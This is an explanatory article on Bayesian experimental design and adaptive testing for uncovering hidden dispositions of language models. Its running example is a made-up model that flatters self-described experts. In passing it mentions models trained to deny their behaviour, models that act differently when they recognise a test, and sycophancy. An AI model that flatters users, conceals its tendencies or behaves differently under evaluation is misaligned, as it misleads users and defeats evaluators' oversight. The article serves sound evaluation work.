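# Designing informative queries to find out what an AI model would do

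## What a hidden disposition is and what a query can show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers, regulators and outside researchers test these models to learn how they will behave after release, such as whether they will refuse dangerous requests or mislead users. They usually send a model inputs and judge its replies. An evaluator may be able to test only a few thousand inputs, while the public will send billions, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

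The target model is the AI model under investigation. A query is one input to it, anything from a single question to a simulated task with files and tools. A disposition is a stable tendency of the target model to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, stated as a probability. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses the word similarly, for stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting correction.

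An invented target model flatters people, but mainly those who claim expertise. If a user gives it a mediocre essay and mentions being a professor of literature, it calls the essay excellent 80% of the time. If the user claims no expertise, it does so 20% of the time. This is a form of sycophancy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines as a tendency to flatter or validate users even when that involves inaccurate or harmful information. An evaluator who tests this model for the first time doesn't know these rates, or that claiming to be a professor affects them.

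### Answers as samples

A language model does not store one answer to each question. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, lay out the steps. The core of the model is a function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Further software turns the scores into probabilities, usually with the formula

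p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where z_i is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then picks a token, typically by a random draw, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Suppose only two words are in play, "excellent" with a score of 2 and "uneven" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "excellent" 88% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 98%, and at 2 it is 73%.

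So the same query can bring praise on Monday and criticism on Tuesday from a model that nobody has touched. For any one query x there is a probability, P(flattery | x), that the answer contains flattery. The disposition is the average of these probabilities over a kind of situation:

disposition = Σ_x w(x) · P(flattery | x),

where w(x) is the share of query x among the situations the evaluator has in mind. A claim such as "the model is sycophantic" leaves out the weights, and often the settings as well. Harding and Sharadin point out that a commercial model comes wrapped in filters on inputs and outputs, and in instructions that the developer inserts ahead of the user's first message. Much of this is invisible from outside. What the evaluator measures is the behaviour of the whole bundle, at the settings in force that day.

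### Disposition and capability

A capability is something the model can do. Harding and Sharadin argue that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried" (their scare quotes). The invented flatterer can criticise an essay, and does so for most ordinary users, but it lacks the tendency to do so for professors.

Capabilities and dispositions call for different tests. Someone measuring a capability wants the model's best performance and can coax it out with better instructions, more tools or more attempts. To measure a disposition, they need to see what the model does without coaxing, or with only as much as real users would apply. Voudouris (2026) criticizes technical reports for using "capability" and "propensity" (the more common word in this literature for a disposition) loosely and for confusing both with scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of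 test questions. Regulators have begun to separate the two. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists capabilities, including offensive cyber skills and long-range planning, separately from propensities, including discriminatory bias and "lawlessness".

Tendencies also differ from capabilities mathematically, because a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, while more of a capability never hurts on a task that needs it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so a timid model that takes the first and a reckless model that takes the third both choose badly. They therefore model success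 as high when the tendency lies inside an "ideal band" and lower on either side. They measured four tendencies, ranging from risk aversion to answering confidently about things the model does not know, and used deliberately easy questions to keep ability out of the measurement. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and tendencies and capabilities together predicted it better than either alone. This is decent evidence that a disposition can be a property of the model and not an artefact of one question set. However, the researchers had pushed the models' tendencies in one direction or the other beforehand, and a tendency that nobody has induced may predict behaviour on new tasks less well.

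Making a model more capable does not necessarily make it safer. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests what models would do if they had dangerous tools, reports that general capability is "largely decoupled" from safety propensity. The Alignment Forum essay *the case for evaluating model behaviors* gives a typical question for a test of dispositions, which is how often a model agrees with a user who is factually wrong.

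### What makes a disposition hidden

The flatterer's fault is hidden mostly because it depends on context. An evaluator who submits a hundred essays without mentioning the author will see praise in about twenty answers and may conclude that the model is a little generous. The relevant context can also lie outside the prompt, for example in whether the model reasons before answering. Kaplan trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the harmful share grew, which an evaluator who tested only the default setting would have missed.

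Other dispositions are hidden because the behaviour they produce is rare. If a behaviour appears in one answer in a thousand, a sample of a hundred answers will contain no examples of it about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905).

Asking the model directly doesn't solve either problem because, as Kaplan argues, a model's description of itself comes from the same parameters whose soundness is in question. Training can also teach a model to deny what it does. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained 56 test models to do this.

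How much stays hidden also depends on the evaluator's access. Black-box access means that the evaluator can only send queries and read the replies. Most outside researchers have only this, as does anyone who reaches a model through a paid programming interface. Fuller access would include the activations, which are the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, and the token scores. In Kaplan's experiment, the internal readings moved with the share of harmful advice even while the answers stayed clean. An evaluator with the token scores can see from one query that "excellent" has an 88% probability of being the next word, while an evaluator without them has to repeat the query many times to get near the same number. Developers who sign the code of practice on artificialintelligenceact.eu commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access, including activations and raw output scores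 where appropriate. Black-box access remains the case to plan for, since methods that need only replies work on any model that takes queries. Its further weakness is that a provider can update the model partway through an investigation without changing its name.

### An example, a pattern or a rate

People who say they want to "find out whether the model flatters users" may have different goals, and queries that serve one goal can be useless for another.

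Sometimes the evaluator wants a single example, perhaps to prove to a developer that the problem exists. Any prompt that produces the behaviour will do, however contrived. The evaluator can have the professor boast of three prizes and ask for a quotation for the book jacket, and can stop at the first absurd compliment. That compliment shows that the behaviour is possible, but it is only weak evidence about its cause. Our model also praises one ordinary user in five, so it might have given the compliment even if the user had not been a professor.

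Identifying the pattern means finding out which features of the situation predict the behaviour. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish "failure cases", or individual instances, from "failure modes", or predictive relationships between inputs and outputs. A developer can repair a failure mode with more confidence, since a patch for one bad prompt may not fix similar prompts. The natural query is a matched pair, with the same essay and the same request, in which the professorship is mentioned once and left out once. With fifty pairs, our flatterer would praise about 40 essays when the professorship is mentioned and about 10 when it isn't. Further pairs have to rule out other explanations. For example, professors may write more formally, and the model may be responding to the formality. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*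 (2026) describes matched prompts as one standard design in sycophancy research; another is to get the model's opinion first and then see whether it changes when the user disagrees.

Pairs like these can refute a plausible explanation. In the experiments of *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), a user's bare opinion led models to agree with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1% across models. Adding a claim of advanced knowledge changed the rate by no more than 4.4% for any model. This result concerns agreement on facts, so it does not rule out a model that compliments only experts. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* treats excessive praise as "social" sycophancy, which need not involve any change in the model's judgment. Models also do respond to credibility in some cases. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) held a claim fixed, varied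 who made it, and found that models more often sided with an apparently reliable source than with a user who contradicted it in the same prompt. "Defers to experts" is therefore at least two hypotheses, one about the user and one about third parties.

Estimating a rate is a different task, because the answer depends on who is asking. If half the test prompts come from professed experts, the flatterer's overall rate is 50%. If 2% of real users claim expertise, the same model's rate is 0.02 × 80% + 0.98 × 20%, or 21.2%. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to single summary scores partly because they are sensitive to the mixture of situations in the benchmark. A rate applies to a particular population of prompts, called the reference distribution, and the queries should be a fair sample from that population. The prompt from the boastful professor with the book jacket doesn't help estimate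 the rate, because the evaluator invented it for being likely to elicit flattery.

Estimating a small rate also takes many answers. Kaplan asks what to make of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9% after a model has been modified. With a thousand answers from each version, that is a rise from four bad answers to nine. The gap is about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could easily produce it.

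### Belief and its measurement in bits

An evaluator learns from a query by updating the probability they assign to each hypothesis about the model. The probability before the answer is the prior, and the probability after it is the posterior. Suppose the evaluator has two hypotheses. Under the "expert" hypothesis, the model praises professors' essays 80% of the time. Under the "uniform" hypothesis, it praises everyone's essays 20% of the time. The evaluator gives the expert hypothesis a prior of 10%.

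The evaluator now sends an essay from a professor, and the model praises it. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.31.

Praise is four times as likely under the expert hypothesis, so each answer that praises multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by four. A second such answer brings its probability to 64%, a third to 88% and a fourth to 97%. This calculation assumes that each answer is independent evidence. Answers to four rewordings of a request about one essay would not be independent, because some quirk of that essay might explain all four. Kaplan asks each question in six paraphrases and, for this reason, counts each question, not each paraphrase, as one independent observation.

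Entropy puts a number on how unsure the evaluator is. For possibilities with probabilities p_i it is

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i,

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, the most that two outcomes can have. A 90/10 split has 0.469 bits, because someone who bets on the likelier outcome will usually be right. That is where our evaluator started. After the first compliment the split is 31/69 and the entropy has gone *up*, to 0.89 bits: the answer was a surprise, and it has unsettled a fairly confident opinion. After the fourth it is down to 0.21. A single answer can raise the evaluator's uncertainty, then, although averaged over the possible answers a query never does.

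Some queries cannot change the evaluator's opinion. An essay with no claim of expertise attached has a 20% chance of praise under both hypotheses, so the posterior equals the prior whatever the model replies. But if the evaluator adds a third hypothesis, that the model praises everyone 80% of the time, they need the plain essay, because they cannot use professors' essays to distinguish that hypothesis from the expert one.

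### The budget

The space of possible prompts has no practical limit. An evaluator who varies ten features of a request, such as the topic, the tone and the user's stated profession, with five values for each, has 5^10 or about 9.8 million combinations. Ten answers to each at one cent an answer would cost close to a million dollars, and simulated tasks that run for many steps cost far more than a cent. Bengio and colleagues use the term "open-ended domains" for settings with so many possible scenarios that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use. Time is also limited. The European code mentions 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, and that has to cover design, debugging and analysis.

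Madras and colleagues include the constraint in their definition of the problem. The target model is a black box with random outputs, the evaluator may send it at most B queries, and at the end the evaluator must name the behaviours that the evidence supports. Entropy gives a rough idea of how large B has to be. If the evaluator grades each answer only as flattery or no flattery, one answer can supply at most 1 bit. Singling out one of 1,024 equally likely hypotheses takes 10 bits, so the evaluator needs at least ten answers, even with perfectly chosen queries and a model that always gives the same answer to the same query. If the evaluator could have predicted each answer with 90% confidence, the maximum drops to 0.469 bits per answer and the evaluator needs at least 22 answers. Real answers are noisy and seldom supply the maximum. A carelessly chosen query, like the plain essay under the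 first two hypotheses, uses up one of the B queries without supplying any information.

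## Listing candidate dispositions and scoring queries by expected information

An evaluator can often work out how much a query is likely to teach them before sending it. To do this, they need to list the dispositions the target model might have and how often a model with each disposition would give each answer. Statisticians call this method Bayesian experimental design. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) used the entropy measure Claude Shannon had devised for communication to compare experiments by how much information they could be expected to provide. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews how the method has developed and its uses in fields from drug discovery to particle physics.

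### The procedure

1. Write the hypothesis set, which is the list of candidate dispositions.
2. Give each hypothesis a prior probability. Equal priors are a reasonable start for someone with no evidence yet.
3. Write the response model, which states how likely each answer to each candidate query is if a given hypothesis is true.
4. Score every candidate query by its expected information gain, the average fall in uncertainty that it should bring.
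5. Send the query with the highest score.
6. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and go back to step 4.

The loop ends when the money runs out or when the evaluator is sure enough. *A Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Finding an Optimal Sequence of Informative Measurements* (2021) reports that Lindley's rule was to continue until the experimenter had gained a preset amount of information.

Most of the work and most of the errors occur in step 3. The evaluator can take the probabilities from a pilot run, from models deliberately trained to have the disposition (such as the 56 in *AuditBench*), or from judgment. Grading answers into a few categories, such as "praise" and "no praise", helps because, as Rainforth and colleagues explain, the score is then a short sum. With free text, the score is an average nested inside another average, and estimates of it are slow to compute and usually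 biased.

Two formulas give the score. Write x for the query, y for the answer and h for the hypothesis. Then

EIG(x) = H[h] − Σ_y P(y | x) · H[h | y, x]

is the evaluator's present uncertainty about the disposition, minus the uncertainty they should expect to have after the answer. The other form is

EIG(x) = H[y | x] − Σ_h P(h) · H[y | h, x],

which is how unpredictable the answer is now, minus how unpredictable it would still be to someone who knew the disposition. The two always agree, because an answer tells exactly as much about the disposition, on average, as the disposition tells about the answer. The second is usually easier to compute, since it needs only the response model and no posteriors. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) reaches the same quantity from forecasting. If a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, expected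 information gain is how much the answer should improve that score.

### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator has four equally likely hypotheses about the flattering model from the previous section: it flatters users who claim expertise, users who say they worked hard, users who write formally, or users who sound anxious. The evaluator therefore starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. For simplicity, assume the model praises a mediocre essay 90% of the time when the cue that triggers its flattery is present and 10% of the time when it is absent, whatever other cues the request contains.

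Query A is a mediocre essay from a user who claims to be a professor. Query B is the same, except that the user also mentions a year of hard work. Query C is a better essay with no cue, which the model would call excellent half the time under any of the four hypotheses.

| Query | Unpredictability of the answer, in bits | Unpredictability once the disposition is known | Expected information gain |
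|---|---|---|---|
| A: expertise | 0.881 | 0.469 | 0.412 |
| B: expertise and hard work | 1.000 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| C: borderline essay, no cue | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

For query A, the chance of praise is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.3, and a 30/70 split has an entropy of 0.881 bits. If the disposition were known, the split would be either 90/10 or 10/90, both of which have an entropy of 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.412 bits.

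An evaluator who ranked queries by how hard their answers are to predict would put B and C joint first, above A, but would learn nothing from asking query C.

The first formula gives the same scores but takes more steps. If A brings praise, the probability of the expertise hypothesis rises from 25% to 75%, and 1.21 bits of uncertainty remain. If A brings no praise, 1.75 bits remain. Weighted by their probabilities of 30% and 70%, these average 1.59 bits, which is 0.41 less than the evaluator started with. After B, 1.47 bits remain whatever the answer. A therefore leaves less uncertainty than B if it brings praise, but that happens only 30% of the time.

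Suppose the evaluator sends B and the model praises the essay. Expertise and hard work now have probabilities of 45% each, and formality and anxiety have 5% each. Repeating B with a new essay would now yield only 0.21 bits of expected information. Query A's score has risen to 0.526 bits because it now separates the two most likely hypotheses. A formally written request from a professor scores slightly higher, at 0.531 bits, and if the model praises that essay too, the probability of the expertise hypothesis rises to 81%. Rainforth and colleagues note that choosing queries one at a time like this usually works better than fixing the whole set in advance.

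The arithmetic assumes that the response model handles combinations of details correctly. If a real model responded to the professorship only when no other detail competed with it, the 90% figure for B would be wrong, and so would the resulting update. When the unknown is a number rather than an item on a list, evaluators often score questions by Fisher information, which measures how precisely one answer determines a trait's value near the current estimate.

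### Greedy choice and looking ahead

The procedure is greedy, meaning it picks the query with the best immediate score and ignores what that query makes possible later. Sometimes planning ahead would not improve the result. *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (2017) studies a questioner who can construct questions freely and so always achieve the ideal split of the remaining possibilities. Each question then removes the same expected amount of uncertainty regardless of the earlier answers, and greedy choice is optimal over several questions. In the worked example, that amount is 0.531 bits, the most that any query with 90/10 answers can provide.

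Guarantees are weaker when evaluators can't build the ideal query. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) sets out the known results for both cases. If each hypothesis fixes the answer to every test, the greedy rule needs on average at most ln(1/p_min) + 1 times as many tests as the best possible strategy, where p_min is the prior of the least likely hypothesis. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, that factor is about eight. This is a worst case, and no efficient method can do substantially better in general unless a standard conjecture of computer science is false. The rule also handles unequal costs if the evaluator divides each test's gain by its price. A one-cent prompt that yields 0.5 bits then scores higher than a long simulated task that yields 0.8 bits for two dollars.

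The guarantee does not hold when answers are noisy. Golovin and colleagues construct a family of problems in which greedy information gain needs more tests than the best strategy by a factor that grows like n/log n, where n is the number of hypotheses. An evaluator could face a similar problem with 1,024 candidate dispositions and a target model that gives ratings from 1 to 10, without knowing which end of the scale the model treats as good. A calibration question would reveal the direction of the scale, but it scores zero because it carries no information about the disposition. Ten other questions would each halve the list for someone who knew the direction. Until the direction is known, a high rating and a low one are equally likely under every disposition, so these ten questions also score zero. The remaining questions don't involve the scale, and each checks a single disposition, so they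 score slightly above zero. The greedy rule therefore selects these and needs about 512 of them on average, while asking the calibration question and then the ten others would identify the disposition in 11 questions.

The problem arises because one unknown, the direction of the scale, affects many answers at once. Golovin and colleagues propose a different score. They list every combination of a disposition and a setting of the nuisance factor, link each pair of combinations that have different dispositions, and prefer the test that breaks the most links, weighted by probability. The calibration question now scores above zero because it rules out half of the combinations. This score has a guarantee similar to the noise-free one. An evaluator who doesn't want to implement it can still devote a few queries to how the target model uses a scale or a format, even if those queries score zero.

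Worst cases are also not typical. The same researchers simulated people choosing between pairs of lotteries and tried to identify which of four economic theories was generating the choices. Greedy information gain clearly beat random tests. Their own method beat information gain when the theories' parameters were fixed, and did marginally worse when the parameters were uncertain. Picking the test with the least predictable outcome, the same mistake as choosing query C, did significantly worse than picking at random.

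The direct way to make question selection less short-sighted is to plan further ahead. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three questions, imagine each possible answer, propose follow-up questions for each answer, and so on. It then asks the opening question with the best expected total score. With three questions and two possible answers, each further step multiplies the number of branches by six. The method saves some computation by storing the estimated probability of each answer under each hypothesis, which does not depend on when the question is asked.

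On a game of twenty questions with 111 possible targets, CA-BED succeeded 82.9% of the time, against 57.7% for a language model that chose its own questions. An older method that looks equally far ahead managed only 60.4%. It treated each answer as certain under each hypothesis, so one odd answer could permanently eliminate the truth. When Arnould and colleagues softened its probabilities and let it stop at 80% confidence, its success rate rose to 90.1%, although its games grew from about 7 questions to 13. On a harder set of murder mysteries, the softened version reached 33.0% and CA-BED 46.0%. Neither comparison isolates the value of looking ahead, but they do suggest that a response model should never assign a probability of 0 or 1. A target model that samples its words at random will sooner or later give an answer that the response model ruled out, and Bayes' rule can't revive a hypothesis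 whose probability has reached zero.

An evaluator can also do the planning before the investigation starts. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that simulate many investigations from the response model and train a neural network to choose the next query from the answers so far. The network can learn to choose a poor first query when it leads to a better second one, and once trained it chooses almost instantly. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) takes a broadly similar approach to training a language model and reports that the improved questioning carries over to domains outside its training. For an evaluator who can easily run a few hundred queries, the greedy rule plus some calibration questions is probably enough. Look-ahead is easier to justify when each query is a resource-intensive simulation and the evaluator can run only a dozen.

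### Letting a language model supply the list

The worked example started with four hypotheses, but in a real investigation someone has to think of them, and a language model can help. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole loop with a language model as the questioner, mostly in games of twenty questions. A second model, the answerer, holds a secret target, such as an animal or a celebrity.

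At each turn, the questioner proposes a varied batch of candidates that might fit the answers so far. It checks every candidate against every earlier answer, discards any that would make one of those answers too unlikely, and gives the remaining candidates equal probabilities. Next, the questioner writes several multiple-choice questions and estimates how likely each answer would be if each remaining candidate were the target. Where possible, these estimates come directly from the model's token probabilities. The program uses them in the second formula to score each question, then asks the one with the highest score.

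The experiments used six language models as questioners, with 100 targets in each of three categories. Compared with prompting the model to ask good questions, the method raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average and never lowered it. With GPT-4o as the questioner, the success rate rose from 45% to 93% on animals, from 45% to 86% on celebrities and from 34% to 64% on miscellaneous things. All six models date from 2024, so the gap may well be smaller for current models, which may ask better questions unaided.

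Removing one component at a time helps show which ones matter. On celebrities, GPT-4o fell from 86% to 64% when the program scored questions only by how unpredictable the answer was, and to 50% when the model was given the same candidate questions and asked to pick the most informative one. Without the check against earlier answers, it fell to 52% on celebrities and from 93% to 25% on animals. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models often propose candidates that contradict earlier answers, and become overconfident as the conversation gets longer. An evaluator who uses a model to keep track of hypotheses should therefore recompute the probabilities outside the model.

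Twenty questions is an easy test for the method because an animal either has feathers or doesn't. A second experiment used a target closer to a disposition, a hidden paragraph describing a person's taste in films. The questioner could ask five questions and was judged on how well its recommendations suited that person. Choosing questions by the full score still beat plain prompting, though by less, and choosing them by unpredictability alone brought no improvement. The paper illustrates why with a question about ice cream, which draws widely varying answers that don't help predict which films someone likes.

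In a behavioural investigation, the questioner would have to estimate how another model would act if it had a certain disposition, which is harder than knowing whether a penguin has feathers. The method kept its advantage when the questioner and the answerer were different models, which is encouraging. But the answerers were trying to answer correctly about a target they had been given, and nobody had trained them to hide it.

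### A case where the list is complete

An evaluator who can measure every candidate beforehand doesn't need to guess the hypotheses or their probabilities. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, does this to identify which model is answering behind a paid interface. The hypotheses are 94 known models, so the uncertainty before any query is log₂ 94 = 6.55 bits. The queries are requests for a one-word reply, for example "Name a sound".

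Parikh built the response model by asking each AI model up to 96 questions, eight times each, and counting how often it gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that each candidate would give the observed answers, then picks the candidate with the highest total. It adds a small constant to every count so that a candidate isn't ruled out by an answer it hasn't given before. With one answer to each of forty random questions, the method identified the right model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% for random guessing.

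Parikh also tested whether the choice of questions matters. A greedy procedure added questions one at a time, each time taking the one that most raised the probability assigned to the true model. This is closely related to expected information gain, but it produces a fixed list that does not adapt to the answers. Parikh used one half of the data to select the questions and the other half to score them. Each question was asked twice.

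| Number of questions | Right model named, random questions | Right model named, selected questions | Advantage in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.8% | 62.0% | 23 |
| 10 | 67.5% | 81.1% | 14 |
| 15 | 80.6% | 90.7% | 10 |
| 20 | 87.9% | 95.8% | 8 |
| 25 | 92.7% | 97.1% | 4 |

Selection matters most when an evaluator can ask only a few questions, because a long enough random list will include plenty of good ones by luck. Ten selected questions did about as well as fifteen random ones. Asking a third fewer questions might not be worth the effort of selection when the answers are one word long, but it saves a lot of time when each question is a simulated task that takes an hour.

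These figures probably overstate the method's performance slightly. The two halves of the data agreed on only four of the first ten questions (bird, dessert, landmark and reptile), and Parikh expects a smaller advantage on models outside the panel. The measured probabilities can also stop being accurate. Identification fell by 6 to 9 points when fourteen of the models received a short instruction to act as a helpful assistant, and by 9 to 16 points with a made-up persona, because Parikh had built the profiles without any such instruction.

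### When the true disposition is missing

Identifying a model from a known catalogue is an unusual case, since nobody has a catalogue of every disposition a language model could have. The procedure also cannot return "none of these", because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, whatever the answers are.

In the worked example, suppose the target model praises everyone 90% of the time, a disposition the evaluator didn't list. The evaluator sends the essay from the hard-working professor, then the formal request from a professor, and gets praise both times. The expertise hypothesis now has a probability of 81%. One of the two top-scoring queries is now the request that mentions only expertise. The evaluator sends it and gets praise again, which raises the probability to 97%. The model will respond to all three queries with praise 73% of the time, and the evaluator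 will then report with high confidence that it flatters experts, even though it flatters everyone.

A plain essay with no cue would have exposed the error. But all four listed hypotheses predict that the model would praise it 10% of the time, so its expected information gain is zero at every step, and the procedure never sends it.

Statisticians call this misspecification. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) defines it as the case in which no setting of the assumed model can reproduce the true output, and warns that the resulting posterior is unreliable or biased. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (Barlas, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that the experimenter relies on the model twice, to choose the experiments and to interpret them, so misspecification does more damage here than in ordinary statistics. Rainforth and colleagues describe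 occasional catastrophic failures in which the procedure keeps sending similar queries. Their extreme example is an experimenter who assumes a relationship is a straight line. The most informative measurements are then always at the two ends of the range, so the experimenter never measures the middle, where a curve would show. A response model can also be wrong for every hypothesis at once, for instance if the target model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

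The obvious fix is to list more dispositions. Suppose the evaluator had included "flatters everyone" with a prior of only 5% and split the rest equally among the other four. After the same three compliments, its probability would be 17%, and the plain essay would be expected to yield 0.32 bits, close to the best score available. Including even an unlikely alternative can therefore give the missing control query a competitive score. A catch-all hypothesis such as "something else" is harder to use because it also needs a response model but makes no particular prediction. Choudhury and colleagues avoid a fixed list by generating new candidates at every turn, although this only helps if the language model can generate the right one.

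Evaluators should also send some queries that they did not choose by score, including plain controls and random draws from ordinary use, and compare the answers with the response model's predictions. In the example, the other top-scoring query for the third step was a request with every cue except expertise, and the evaluator would have expected praise from it only 25% of the time. One such surprise proves little, but several in a row suggest that the model's true disposition is not on the list. Another warning sign is a best match that changes from one run to the next. In Parikh's audit of 96 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which hosts serve models), four did not match the model they claimed to serve, and the best match for two of those changed between runs. Parikh therefore does not treat the best match as the model behind either endpoint.

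More technical remedies cover only part of the problem. Barlas and colleagues replace the usual probabilities with a loss function that gives less weight to suspicious data. In a simulated search for two hidden signal sources, their method found both when some readings were corrupted, and the standard method found neither. They tested it on outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, which are different problems from leaving a hypothesis off the list.

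In some investigations, the evaluator does not need a list of alternatives. *Betting against the simulator* (2026) considers a provider who advertises one model but may secretly answer some queries with a cheaper one. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, compares its replies with the provider's, and in effect bets that they differ. During the audit, the method learns which prompts best reveal a difference, while still trying some it has seldom used. It needed up to 61% fewer queries than choosing prompts uniformly, and did not require guessing what the substitute was. But it relies on a copy of the advertised model, and someone examining a new model for unknown dispositions has no well-behaved copy to compare it with.

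## Choosing questions from an existing bank

An evaluator can sometimes take queries from public benchmarks, which hold thousands of questions, instead of writing new ones. Leaderboards often record how earlier models answered each question. An evaluator who wants to measure how strongly the target model has a trait, rather than identify which disposition on a list it has, can use those records to pick the few questions that will give a precise estimate. Educational testers have long done this with adaptive tests, in which each question depends on the answers so far, so candidates skip questions that are too easy or too hard for them.

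### Placing a model on a scale

Adaptive tests rely on item response theory, a branch of statistics that puts test-takers and questions (called items) on the same scale. Each test-taker has a trait level θ and each question has a difficulty b. In the one-parameter logistic model, also known as the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it succeeds 73% of the time, and at two units 88%. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination a as well:

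P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

When a question's discrimination (*a*) is large, the success rate climbs steeply as a model's ability passes the question's difficulty. When *a* is near zero, strong and weak models do about equally well, which can mean the question is faulty. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many low-discrimination questions had the wrong answer in the key.

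To measure a disposition, the evaluator replaces "answers correctly" with "shows the behaviour". θ then represents the strength of the tendency, and a high b means only models with a strong tendency show the behaviour on that question. A request for blunt criticism of a poor essay would have a high b for flattery.

Before the test starts, the evaluator has to find each question's difficulty by calibration, which means fitting the formula to the answers of earlier models. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest form, which sets the average model's ability to zero and gives a question with average score p the difficulty log((1 − p)/p). A question that 73% of earlier models pass has a difficulty of about −1, and one that 12% pass has a difficulty of about 2.

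The next question is the one with the most Fisher information at the current estimate of θ. For both logistic models this is

I = a² · P · (1 − P),

with a = 1 in the one-parameter case. A question that the model would answer correctly half the time carries 0.25 units, and one that it would get right 90% of the time carries 0.09. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of the estimate is 1/√(total information). A standard error of 0.5 therefore needs a total of 4 units, which takes 16 questions of the 50/50 kind or about 45 of the 90/10 kind. If the 50/50 questions had a discrimination of 2, four would be enough.

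Because of the factor a², the borderline essay in the previous section would carry no Fisher information, since its discrimination is zero.

*Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the full loop. The test starts at θ = 0, with the question whose difficulty is closest to 0. After each answer, the program recomputes θ as the mean of its posterior distribution. If the prior is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, one right answer to a question of difficulty 0 raises the estimate to about 0.4. The program then picks at random from the five questions that are most informative at the new estimate, to avoid relying on one type of question. The test ends when the standard error falls below a preset threshold, with a minimum of 30 questions and a maximum of 500. Li and colleagues calibrated the questions on more than 3,000 models. On HellaSwag, a benchmark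 of common-sense reasoning, 41 of the 5,600 questions were enough to estimate a model's θ to within 0.157, on average, of the estimate from the whole bank.

### How much adaptive selection saves

Hofmann and colleagues tested the two-parameter version on a task in which the right questions change quickly. After calibrating the questions on 102 other models, they followed six language models through training on six benchmarks, with 61 to 94 saved snapshots of each model. An early snapshot is close to guessing and a late one is competent, so no single short list of questions suits both.

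To check that a score meant something beyond its own benchmark, they used it to predict the model's rank on a second benchmark of the same ability. With 50 random questions scored by ordinary accuracy, the prediction was off by 15.2 places on average. Scoring random questions with the logistic model reduced the error to 11.1 places, and adding adaptive selection reduced it to 8.8. Adaptive selection made more of a difference to the jitter between successive snapshots, bringing it down to 6.5 on their index, whereas logistic scoring alone lowered it only from 19.1 to 15.7. On both measures, 50 adaptive questions did better than 500 random ones scored by accuracy. An evaluator who has calibration data but can't run an adaptive test can still get much of the gain in predictive value by scoring with the logistic model.

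Adaptive selection also picked fewer mislabelled questions. In 100-question tests drawn from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, random selection included 0.75 mislabelled questions on average and adaptive selection 0.01. A fixed test length works poorly because the number of questions needed can change as a model trains. With a stopping rule based on the standard error, one model's test on HellaSwag ended after about 20 questions early in training and after more than 80 midway through.

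Many dispositions are measured by scores rather than right or wrong answers, as when a judge rates flattery from 1 to 7. Balkır and colleagues extend the one-parameter model to such scores by keeping the same curve for the average score and making the spread around it widest in the middle of the scale. They applied it to 21 models on tasks such as summarising and translating, ranking four held-out models at a time. With about 2% of the questions, the adaptive ranking had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking from the full benchmark, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random questions and 0.71 for a fixed set of the most discriminating questions. When the method ranked one model above another with 95% confidence, it was right 99% of the time. However, it reported 51% of pairs as ties, while the full data showed ties in 26%. The 2% figure also excludes the evaluations needed for calibration,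 so the method saves work overall only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

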